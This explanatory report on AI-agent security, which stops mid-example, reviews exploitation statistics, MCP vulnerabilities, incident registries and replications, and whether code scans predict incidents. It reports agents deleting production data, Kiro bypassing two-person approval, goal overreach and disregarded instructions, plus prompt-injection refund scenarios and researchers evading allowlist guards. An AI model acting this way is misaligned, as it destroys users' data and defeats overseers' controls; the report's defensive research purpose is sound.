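The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. An attack on a honeypot counts as evidence, but a researcher's proof of concept or a scan of the internet for vulnerable systems does not.

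The catalogue held 1,484 vulnerabilities at the end of 2025, 245 of them added that year, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (2026). A vulnerability's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is attacking it, because in the December 2022 test the catalogue contained only 5.9% of the CVEs with recorded attempts.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to consider a vulnerability's catalogue status along with whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they gain. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix a known exploited flaw on an exposed system if attackers can automate the exploit and gain full control. No public database shows whether the shop's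 own agent is exposed, so the shop has to check this itself.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers exploit, and how soon

Estimates of the exploited share differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | CVEs with any recorded attempt from July 2016 to December 2022 | 6.4% of 192,035 |
| VulnCheck | CVEs with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, compared with CVEs published in that period | 1.4% |
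| CISA's catalogue | Entries at the end of 2025, compared with the CVEs that EPSS scored in June 2026 | About 0.5% of 318,000 |

The 1.4% figure comes from *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities. The figure was 1.9% a year earlier. It is the ratio of newly exploited CVEs to newly published ones, not the share of new CVEs that were exploited, because many of the 495 newly exploited CVEs were published in earlier years. The ratio can also fall while more vulnerabilities are being exploited. VulnCheck added 495 in six months, a slightly faster pace than in 2025, when it added 884 over the whole year, but the number of published CVEs grew faster still.

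Attackers often start before or soon after a CVE appears. The figures in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) give this breakdown:

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1–4 years | 24% | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 13% | 11% |

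The median time to exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days, according to VulnCheck. It fell mainly because a smaller share of the exploited vulnerabilities were more than a year old. The share exploited within a month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the lower median doesn't show that attackers became much faster. These times describe only the small minority of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

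### From 1,000 findings to one exploited vulnerability

Suppose a scanner for agent code produces 1,000 findings across many open-source projects.

| Step | Share that passes | Measured or assumed | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | – | – | 1,000 |
| Real flaws | 73% | Measured: Wang and colleagues confirmed 73 of 100 AgentFlow reports | 730 |
| Flaws that receive a CVE | 10% | Assumed | 73 |
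| CVEs that attackers exploit | 1.3% | Measured: 14 of 1,061 CVEs that people found with AI tools, according to VulnCheck | About 1 |

The last measured share comes from software of all kinds, so applying it to agents is also an assumption. Because of chance alone, the share could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The definition of exploitation affects the estimate more. The expected number of exploited CVEs among the 73 would be about five using the 6.4% from Jacobs and colleagues, and about one third using the catalogue's 0.5%.

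The share that receives a CVE is the least certain input. The expected number of exploited CVEs would be about 0.1 if that share were 1%, and nearly five if it were 50%. Results from Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's models to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, suggest a low share. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from the project, and VulnCheck counts 126 published CVEs and one confirmed case of exploitation among them. That is 5.5 CVEs and 0.04 exploited vulnerabilities per 1,000 findings. Both numbers will probably rise, because developers need time to fix and publish flaws, and attackers often take months to exploit them.

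One exploited vulnerability in popular software can mean thousands of victims, so we can infer little about total harm even from an expected count of one. The calculation also leaves out attacks on flaws that nobody has reported. Nearly a quarter of the exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE entries were published, so attackers don't depend on them to find flaws.

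The method does not work for the shop's own agent. Companies rarely request a CVE for a program that only they use, so the share reported would be close to zero and the calculation would predict no exploited vulnerabilities, even though the shop could still lose money through `issue_refund`.

### Two collections of MCP vulnerabilities

There are still few records of vulnerabilities in agent software. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records up to February 2026. "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip design and other fields, so they kept only 24. Of these, 11 concerned MCP servers, eight concerned clients, and five concerned software kits for building them.

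Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in the same month for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They found 116 records and kept 35, all about open-source MCP servers, compared with the 11 server records kept by He and colleagues. The two teams started from almost the same list, so the number of known MCP vulnerabilities depends on judgment.

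Shi and colleagues then searched the issue pages of 100 popular MCP projects and found 18 more vulnerabilities, for a total of 53 across 45 servers. About a third of the total therefore came from outside the vulnerability database, and EPSS and CISA's catalogue only cover flaws that have a CVE. This gap may be wider across AI software as a whole. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used a classifier to identify 312,868 security discussions in AI projects, and found that such discussions were growing much faster than CVE reports. But many of those posts are questions or repeated reports, so counting them doesn't give the number of flaws.

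Both collections mostly contain familiar kinds of flaws. Insufficient input validation contributed to 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities in the first collection. In the second, 43 of the 53 involved untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation, the pattern that taint tracking is designed to detect. Scans for such paths are therefore relevant to agent software, though they might not have found these particular flaws. Other kinds may also be more common than these counts suggest, because researchers tend to report the kinds they know how to find.

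He and colleagues report that 21 of their 24 vulnerabilities (87.5%) are rated high or critical in severity. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97%, and three of the critical entries come from one project. Serious flaws are also more likely to receive a CVE. He and colleagues describe the collection as a starting point rather than a complete picture.

Neither study measured what share of the MCP vulnerabilities attackers exploited, but Shi and colleagues did measure how long an attacker would have had. When developers fixed a flaw, they took an average of 37 days. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when data collection ended. Of 41 fixes, four left the flaw exploitable.

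### High severity with low predicted exploitation

A larger collection of vulnerabilities allows a comparison between severity and predicted exploitation. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searched the code changes cited in GitHub security advisories for signs that AI coding agents had helped fix the vulnerabilities, and found such signs for 469 advisories. Most of the evidence was a line in the change's description crediting a tool such as Claude or Copilot. The collection is not specific to flaws in agents, since the vulnerable software could be of any kind and a person may have written the original flaw.

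Of the 469 advisories, 53% were rated high or critical in severity. EPSS estimates the chance of a recorded attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Among the 369 advisories with an EPSS score, the median was 0.35%, and only two were above 10%.

Other advisories from the same months looked almost identical, with 50% at high or critical severity and a median EPSS score of 0.0034. High severity combined with a low predicted chance of exploitation is therefore typical of security advisories in general and has little to do with AI-assisted fixes. CVSS rates how much damage an exploit could do, and attackers don't exploit most of the flaws rated as serious.

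OpenClaw had 629 of the 35,774 advisories in the wider database, more than any other project. These records are one of the few large sets of vulnerability data for a single agent, though the count partly reflects OpenClaw's popularity.

EPSS may also underestimate attacks on agents. Jacobs and colleagues warn that their sensors mainly detect network attacks with a known signature. If a customer hides an instruction in a complaint telling a shop's agent to issue a refund, the message and the payment both look ordinary, so a network sensor would have no signature to detect. A low score is better evidence about conventional flaws in agent software, such as a server that accepts commands without a login, than about hidden instructions.

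Attackers exploit those conventional flaws. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* (2026) reports that in March 2026 they began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Techzine (2026) reports that attackers had also exploited another Langflow flaw in 2025. VulnCheck's list of exploited products also includes AI gateways, so attackers can get in through a gateway that protects an agent's tools.

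### When a model can write the exploit

Writing an exploit used to require scarce skills, which kept most attackers from exploiting many published vulnerabilities. CVE-Genie, a research system made of several language-model agents, starts from a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software and tries to produce a working exploit. It succeeded for 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%), at an average of about $2.77 each. If that average also applies to the failed attempts, each success cost about $5.44.

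Running a similar system on every CVE published in the first half of 2026 would cost about $100,000, at $2.77 per attempt. Older exploitation rates may therefore be too low for the coming years, because they come from a period when only some vulnerabilities had a working exploit. In the data of Jacobs and colleagues, about 13% of CVEs had published exploit code, and having it was a strong sign of future attacks. Once attackers can produce an exploit privately within hours, the absence of a public one is much less reassuring. Langflow may be an early example, since no public exploit existed when the attacks began. Techzine reports that the security company Endor Labs believes the attackers worked from the advisory alone, but this doesn't show whether they used a model.

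A public exploit may also become a weaker sign that a vulnerability will be attacked. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers. The number of vulnerabilities with an exploit from the same year rose by 16.5%, but much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. A prediction model that treats every upload as a working exploit would score these vulnerabilities too high. Empirical Security says version 5 of EPSS better identifies which published code indicates a real risk.

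The case against a large rise in attacks is that writing the exploit is only part of an attacker's cost. The attacker also has to find vulnerable systems, avoid detection and turn access into money. In a hypothetical campaign, the exploit costs $5,000 and everything else costs $20,000, so a nearly free exploit cuts the total by only a fifth. If each victim yields $50, the attacker needs about 400 victims to break even instead of 500. Widely used software therefore remains the best target, and most vulnerabilities still aren't worth attacking.

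The figures for the first half of 2026 fit this second reading better, because the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities grew only modestly while publications surged. The exploited share among vulnerabilities found with AI tools, which VulnCheck also points to as low, is 1.3%. That is almost the same as the 1.4% ratio for all CVEs, so it gives little reason to think AI-found flaws are safer than others. The data end in June 2026 and can't reflect attacks with models released since then. An operator who uses the earlier calculation could therefore repeat it with a higher exploited share. At five times the measured rate, the 1,000 findings would lead to about five exploited vulnerabilities instead of one.

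Cheaper exploits could make more difference for software with a single user. Suppose an attacker could take $2,000 from the shop's refund agent after spending $5,000 to develop the exploit and $500 on everything else. The attacker would lose $3,500, but would make about $1,500 if the exploit were nearly free. But CVE-Genie's price doesn't apply directly to this attack, because CVE-Genie starts with a published description of the flaw and a copy of the software. The shop's attacker would have neither and would have to find the flaw by sending messages to a running agent.

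## Do scan results track agent incidents?

No published study appears to have tested whether agents with worse scan results have more incidents. Testing this would require scan results, incident counts and usage data for the same agents, and nobody seems to have published all three together.

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) came closest to answering this question in *Scanning the Harness*. They scanned 3,171 public repositories that configure AI coding agents. Of the 2,660 that combined several kinds of configuration, 409 (15.4%) had at least one security exposure, such as broad permission to run commands or an MCP package with no fixed version. They distinguished what a file declares, how the agent's software interprets it, and what happens in deployment, but studied only the first two.

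Even declarations were easy to misread. The researchers' scanner treated permission to run any `find` command as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. But Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use of `find`, so the researchers removed 62 findings. The separate program they had written to check the scanner made the same mistake.

### Incident records without a count of use

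*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to September 2026. It counts harm as "realized" only if a real party suffered a consequence. A generative AI system took the action itself in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm.

It would be a mistake to read this as "agents cause harm 24% of the time". The share depends on how the events became public:

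| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability that researchers or vendors disclosed | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

The share of records with realized harm would have fallen to 16% if researchers had disclosed another 164 vulnerabilities that harmed nobody, even though agents would have been no safer. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

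This also affects comparisons within the registry. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants, but most of the records about assistants are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy.

A failure rate would require a count of deployments or, better, of agent actions. Kumar, HN and colleagues point out that the registry has neither.

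In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources also don't report whether a control worked, and the agent's level of access to tools is unknown in all 487. The authors disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

Other incident databases have similar gaps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two of these databases and finds that reports rarely record whether an action needed approval. The paper argues that a person's ability to stop a failing agent depends on how the deployment is configured as well as on the model.

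### Attacks in demonstrations and mistakes in real use

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the reported causes of incidents by rebuilding the incidents. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses several AI agents to find reports, check them against primary sources and build offline copies of the events. The final set has 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which the agent's own choice caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. The rest came from vendors' evaluations and threat reports.

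| | Harm in real use | Researchers' demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 72 | 89 |
| No attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |
| Other attacks | 8 | 12 |

A scanner designed around the demonstrations would focus on paths from untrusted text to dangerous tools. Such paths matter, but prompt injection accounts for only 2 of the 72 incidents with real harm. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases, and it usually happened while the agent was doing ordinary work.

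The share of harm that happens without an attacker is uncertain. It is 86% in this catalogue but 42% (34 of 81) in the comparable part of the Agent Incident Registry. Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and they count attack campaigns from threat reports separately, while the registry also covers misuse. Both sources may miss successful attacks, since a company will notice a deleted database sooner than a quiet theft of data.

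Language models labelled the incidents. Another model then labelled the 72 incidents again without seeing the first labels. Its labels matched the first ones in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker and in 55 on the main cause, so the counts for individual causes are approximate.

### The Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, whose founder was using the agent to build software. He had told it many times to change nothing without permission. According to a report on the incident, the agent could delete the database because it was developing on the same one that the live site used.

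To test this explanation, Wang, Alam and colleagues built a small project in which a user asks an agent to repair a search function. In simplified form, the project contains something like this:

```
# .env
DATABASE_URL=postgres://db.example.com/production

# Makefile
test:
	python tests/setup_tables.py   # deletes and recreates a table
	pytest
```

In one experiment, an agent that runs `make test` to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records because the tests use a shared database. The control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Agents using five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

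A scan would probably have missed this hazard. Teams usually keep `.env` files out of their repositories because those files contain passwords, so a scan would not show which database the tests use. Diplomat-agent also skips test folders, which is where this deletion happens. The project belongs to the user, so a scan of Replit's agent code would not include it. That scan might show that the agent can run shell commands, but every coding agent needs to do that.

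The result also depended on the model. GPT-5.6-luna, one of the five, wiped nothing in 60 further sessions, although the files were equally dangerous.

In another incident, Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` and removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources, and records the ones it manages in a state file. The command deletes whatever that file lists, which can be a single test server or all of a company's production systems. Teams often store the state file outside the repository.

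But a scan of the configuration files and infrastructure code could have found warning signs. The coding agent might have been allowed to run Terraform without asking for approval, and the infrastructure code might have lacked Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting, which makes a plan to delete a protected resource fail. A scanner that reads only the agent's Python functions would miss both problems.

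The cause of this deletion is less well established. In one re-creation of the incident, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted nothing in 12 sessions, half of them in the commercial products Codex CLI and Claude Code. No model reproduced the deletion in a second re-creation, which used cloud-management tools. The researchers suggest that the public report leaves out too much of what happened earlier in the session.

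### Which causes would a scan reveal?

The sorting below is inferred from the definitions of the causes and from a few well-described cases. Nobody appears to have scanned the code behind all 72 incidents.

| Main cause | Incidents | What a scan might find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | No limit on an amount, no check on a file path | Which database an address points to |
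| Unchecked authority | 21 | No approval or limit for a powerful action | Access that the agent inherits from an employee |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Open network access, no sandbox | The model's decision to go beyond its task |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | A rule that appears only in the prompt | A rule that the user gives in conversation |
| Prompt injection | 2 | A path from outside text to a powerful tool | The attacker's text |
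| Other causes | 9 | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

Unchecked authority is the type of incident that best matches what a scan checks for. In these incidents, the agent did roughly what someone asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or sent for approval. If the agent's code contains the tool used for that step, a missing approval requirement is the kind of gap that diplomat-agent looks for.

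The security gap can also be in the permissions on an employee's account. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person approval and took an AWS service offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. Under either explanation, the agent's source code would not have shown how much access the engineer had.

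Wrong-target incidents vary more in whether a scan could flag the risk. One agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent tokens worth about $441,000 because it used the wrong unit. A scanner could flag a transfer function with no maximum amount, just as it could flag `issue_refund`, but scanning the same code would not reveal that a database address points to production.

When an agent disregards an instruction, a scan may still be able to find a related gap in the code. An OpenClaw assistant was told to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it shortened its conversation history, and then deleted more than 200 emails. A scan of the email tool might have shown that the code itself did not require approval for deletions.

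Goal overreach is harder to judge from code. A scanner can check whether an agent has a sandbox, but many useful agents need internet access, and the code doesn't show when the model will use that access for something outside the task.

If a scan could reveal a relevant gap in every unchecked-authority incident and half of the wrong-target ones, it would cover about 32 of the 72 incidents, or 45%. The half is a guess. The share would be 29% if scans could reveal a gap in none of the wrong-target incidents, and 61% if they could in all of them.

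Some causes of agent incidents arise only when the agent runs. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, returned to the moment before the first harmful step and changed one thing at a time. In 63 of these sessions, removing the user's request for that step or the pressure to finish at least halved the harm. A static scan can't check users' future requests because they aren't in the repository.

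### Guards that prevented the harm

The same experiments give some support to scanning, because guards of the kinds scanners count did prevent harm. The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents. The five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). The paper's headline figure, that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm, also includes harm reproduced with older models and after changes to the replications.

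About half of the replications also ran with one or more defences. When a user had to confirm the agent's actions, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. This suggests that a missing confirmation step can affect whether an agent causes harm.

However, the user in these tests was a program that approved only actions requested in the task. Real people are less reliable, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts showed. The researchers also did not try to get around the confirmation step, though they did try to get around other defences. With only 27 sessions per model, the true harm rate for a given model could be as high as 12%.

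Confirmation may also have made GPT-5.6-luna less useful. The model finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without it. These comparisons cover different sets of tasks, so they don't clearly show how confirmation affects task completion.

Allowlists, spending caps and limited credentials did nearly as well at first. Across the five models, agents with such checks caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (4%). The researchers then changed the form of the harmful action so it no longer matched the check, and harm rose to 98 of 352 sessions (28%). For example, one check blocked web addresses on a list, so they moved the same data to an unlisted address.

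A small difference in a guard can determine whether it works. In one replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it applied to a fingerprint of the tool's description. A scanner that only looks for an approval check would count both versions as guarded.

Even an attentive person would sometimes have trouble spotting the problem. Apple's iCloud can store a file online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. In one incident, an agent copied such placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, so the user lost the files. Codex CLI and Claude Code both repeated this mistake in every test, although both ran without approval prompts. An approval prompt such as "Delete the originals?" would sound reasonable to someone who believed the copies were complete.

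The environment mattered much more than the choice among the five models. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. This gives some hope of predicting incidents from facts checked beforehand, although each replication's environment includes the user's task and the data that tools return, which a repository may not contain. The 2% figure covers only current models. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 incidents that none of the five did.

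### Designing the missing study

A study comparing scan results with incidents should follow deployments rather than repositories, because many incidents involve the same few products. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, and OpenAI's in 50. If two companies run the same version of Claude Code and only one loses a database, the product's code can't explain the difference, but the companies' permissions, settings and projects might.

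A company that hosts agents for many customers would be well placed to do the study, because it already records how much each customer uses them. It could start with several thousand deployments and:

1. Scan the code and configuration of each one, and record any guards outside the repository, such as gateway rules.
2. Count the tool calls with side effects over the next year.
3. Count incidents in the same way for every deployment, including those that customers never report.
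4. Compare incident rates between deployments with different scan results.

The scan has to come before the incidents. A shop that loses $2,000 through `issue_refund` will probably add a limit the next day. Researchers who scanned its code a month later would find a guarded agent with a past incident, and might wrongly conclude that guards don't help.

The comparison also has to account for other differences between deployments. A count regression, a statistical model for numbers of events, can do this:

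log(expected incidents) = log(use) + *b*₀ + *b*₁ × scan result + *b*₂ × popularity + *b*₃ × permissions + *b*₄ × model

With the term log(use) in the model, the predicted number of incidents doubles when the number of calls doubles. If the scan result is 1 for agents with an unguarded payment tool and 0 for the others, *e* raised to the power *b*₁ is the incident rate of agents with the tool divided by the rate of those without it. A *b*₁ of 0.69 would mean that agents with the tool have about twice the incident rate.

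Popular agents attract more attackers and, as with reported vulnerabilities, more scrutiny. Permissions matter because an agent that can only read data cannot delete it, however few checks its code contains. In practice, the analysis needs several terms for the language model, one for each alternative. If an operator changes models in June, the study should treat the months before and after as separate periods.

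*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) used a similar regression to compare code written by AI agents with code written by people, but it counted findings per line instead of incidents per use. The agents' code had 14% more security findings from Semgrep and 51% more high-severity ones, and it needed bug fixes more often. Security fixes were 20% more frequent, but the uncertainty range was from 18% less frequent to 75% more, so the study couldn't show that the extra findings led to more security fixes.

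A quicker study could use GitHub issue reports. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found 547 safety failures among 16,586 reports about AI coding tools. Researchers could compare the number of failures per tool with a scan of its code. But the final dataset focuses on 13 repositories, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. Tools with more users would also receive more reports.

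Even a good regression can't fully separate the effect of guards from the effect of the teams that write them. Careful teams may add more guards and also test more, choose better models and watch their agents more closely. The hosting company could avoid this problem by turning on a new guard for a random half of its customers first and comparing the two halves.

### How many incidents the study needs

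The number of incidents limits what the study can detect. Suppose agents with a poor scan result have twice the incident rate of the others, and both groups have the same amount of use. About a third of the incidents will then come from the group with good results and two thirds from the other. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the required number of incidents is

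(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/⅓ + 1/⅔) / (ln 2)² ≈ 73.5

or about 74 in all. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The number changes quickly with the size of the difference and the balance between the groups:

| Difference in incident rates | Share of use with a poor scan result | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three times | 50% | 35 |
| Twice | 50% | 74 |
| 1.5 times | 50% | 199 |
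| Twice | 90% | 328 |
| Twice | 6.2% | 159 |

The 90% row shows why scanning only the agents that had incidents isn't enough. If a poor result doubles the incident rate and 90% of all use involves an agent with a poor result, then about 95% of incidents will involve such an agent. That is hard to distinguish from the 90% expected if the scan predicted nothing. The last row uses the share of setups in which Kapner and colleagues found broad pre-approval of commands or tools.

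Scanner errors further increase the number of incidents a study needs. If the scan puts 20% of the use in each group into the wrong group, a doubled incident rate will look only 1.5 times as high, and the study will need 199 incidents instead of 74. Errors of this size are plausible. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of MCP servers, found that 56% of its scanner's findings were correct. The share was 79 to 93% for problems that a narrow pattern can identify, but only 17 to 24% for problems that depend on what the program later does with a value, as many questions about guards do.

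The difference also shrinks if a scan is relevant to only some incidents. If missing guards double the rate of half of all incidents and don't affect the rest, the overall rate is again 1.5 times as high. The study should therefore test specific predictions, such as whether refund tools without an amount limit cause excessive refunds more often.

The calculation also assumes that incidents occur independently. In practice, a few badly run deployments may cause many of them. Suppose deployments with good scan results average two incidents a year and the others average four. If incidents were independent, 13 deployments in each group would be enough. If the underlying rates vary so much within each group that their standard deviation equals their mean, the study would need about 45 in each group, with about 270 incidents in total.

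Serious incidents are probably much rarer than that. If there were one incident a year for every 100 deployments with good scan results and two for every 100 with poor results, the study would have to follow about 4,900 deployments for a year to collect 74 incidents. The ROGUE-AI catalogue contains almost that many real-world incidents (72), but they come from unrelated products with unknown amounts of use, so they can't replace the study.

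### Predicting company breaches from outside

In similar work on companies, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) predicted security incidents from 258 measurements that an outsider can make. These included misconfigured servers and the number of an organisation's internet addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. The researchers used misconfiguration data from February to July 2013 to predict incidents from August 2013 onwards. They trained their model on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones. The model identified 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

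Those results are good, but most organisations that such a model flags will not have an incident. If 1% of organisations have one in a given period, the model will correctly flag nine in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 99, so only about one flagged organisation in 12 will have an incident. An insurer could still use the model to set prices, but a flag would be a poor reason to say that a particular company is about to suffer a breach.

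The misconfigurations are the closest equivalent to findings in a code scan. On their own, they predicted incidents worse than any other group of measurements, but they still improved the predictions when Liu and colleagues combined them with the other data. The most predictive group described how malicious activity from an organisation's network rose and fell over time, which partly reflects how quickly its staff deal with problems. A study of agents could record how quickly each team fixes its findings, as well as how many it has.

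Predictions of this kind depend heavily on which incidents become public. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) warns that inconsistent reporting distorts breach data, and that outside ratings miss many of a company's internal controls. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) studied botnet infections, in which outsiders secretly control an organisation's computers. These can be measured without relying on companies to report them. Across nearly 37,000 organisations, infection rates were higher where certain services were misconfigured or people used file-sharing software. For the shop's refund agent, a similar measure would be the number of wrong refunds that staff find in a random sample of payment records.

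A model may also work less well on a different type of incident. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, predicted breaches from the technologies on companies' websites, such as content management systems and advertising trackers. A model trained on general security incidents had an AUROC of 0.92 on such incidents but 0.79 on ransomware attacks. A scanner that predicts wrongful refunds might similarly be much worse at predicting deleted databases.

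Some of the model's accuracy may come from recognising the kind of company that appears in breach reports. The companies without incidents came from a list of popular websites, and the technologies on a site can reveal a company's size and business as well as its security. The researchers also appear to have collected most of the website data after the incidents, so some companies may have changed their sites in response.

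A measure can predict risk without being a cause of it. In *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), measures based on customer reviews helped predict a company's cyber risk. An insurer can use that relationship without explaining it, but a company would not become more secure by buying better reviews. Similarly, scan results could predict incidents because careless teams write fewer guards. If so, a team that added the word "confirm" to its functions would get a better scan result but have just as many incidents.

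## Using and reporting a scan result

No study has linked scan results to incident rates, but many uses of a scan don't depend on such a link. A developer who wants a list of what an agent can do needs much less evidence than a company that tells a regulator its agent is safe. The table starts with the use that needs the least evidence.

| Use | What would justify it | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|
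| Inventory of what an agent can do | A comparison with the tools that the running agent offers its model | Treating the list as complete |
| List for human review | A sample showing that enough findings are real to repay the reading | Treating unflagged calls as safe |
| Check on new code | A trial on known unsafe examples | Treating a passed check as approval |
| Trend within one project | The same scanner and settings on the old and new releases | Comparing counts from different scanner versions |
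| Comparison between projects | Hand-checked samples from each project, including guards outside the code | Ranking projects by their raw percentages |
| Statement about risk to customers or regulators | Tests of the deployed configuration and a count of incidents per unit of use | Converting findings into a probability of harm |

For an inventory, the scanner only has to find the side effects, so its errors about guards don't matter. It can still miss some tools. According to its documentation, *diplomat-agent* recognises an MCP tool marked `@mcp.tool` but not one marked with a directly imported `@tool`, and it can't read MCP servers written in TypeScript. A developer can catch such omissions by starting the agent, requesting each server's list of tools, and checking every tool that the scan doesn't mention, some of which will be harmless lookups.

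The value of a review list depends on its precision and on how much harm a missed flaw would do. If a finding takes ten minutes to read, a reviewer spends about 13 minutes per real flaw at 75% precision and 50 minutes at 20%. Spending 50 minutes to find a flaw is reasonable for a payment tool but hard to justify if the flaw only overwrites a temporary file.

Some scanner errors that would badly distort the percentage of unguarded tools do little harm in a check on new code. If the scanner can't detect the shop's gateway, it will report every existing payment tool as unguarded. The team has already reviewed those tools, so the check only has to flag a new one when a developer adds it.

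### GitHub's scans

GitHub now offers scans at several points in development. *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes scans of existing code, checks on pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval), and a command that reviews a developer's local changes.

Two of the features have confusingly similar names. AI Scan uses AI to look for flaws in ordinary code, while AI applications scanning looks for risks such as indirect prompt injection in agents and other AI software. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* explains that turning on one doesn't turn on the other. On pull requests, AI Scan covers only languages that CodeQL does not, such as PHP and Terraform configuration. The shop's refund tool is in Python, which CodeQL covers, so a pull request that only removed the tool's limit on refund amounts would not trigger AI Scan.

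AI Scan's findings on pull requests are advisory. They don't fail the code scanning check and can't block a merge, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). AI Scan also skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a repository in which outside contributors usually work.

On 28 October 2026, GitHub extended AI Scan to whole repositories in a public preview. This version can also find flaws in languages that CodeQL covers, so it could examine the refund tool. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) describes an AI agent that has a fixed time to explore the latest code and concentrates on the parts most likely to contain vulnerabilities.

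That design suits a review list but makes the number of alerts a poor measure of change over time. After a developer merges a fix, the alert stays open until someone starts a new scan. AI Scan also skips issues that CodeQL already reports, so turning on CodeQL could reduce the number of AI Scan findings even if the code stays the same. And because the agent chooses where to look, two scans of the same code may examine different files.

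According to Pogorelec, GitHub says it detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities from January to October 2026. This total also can't show whether code is getting safer without the number of repositories or lines scanned.

### Committed inventories and failing builds

Other scanners can block a code change. Palo Alto Networks' *Pull Request scans* describes a check that can block a merge. The early-stage scanner toolfence can fail a build for findings it rates "high", though its documentation says that blocking calls at runtime requires a separate layer. Diplomat-agent's `--fail-on-unchecked` option fails the build when a developer adds an unguarded call.

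Diplomat-agent can also write its results to a file called `toolcalls.yaml`, which the team commits alongside the code. In the format that Guarnelli shows, the entry for the refund tool would look roughly like this:

```yaml
tool_calls:
  - function: issue_refund
    file: support/refunds.py
    line: 14
    actions:
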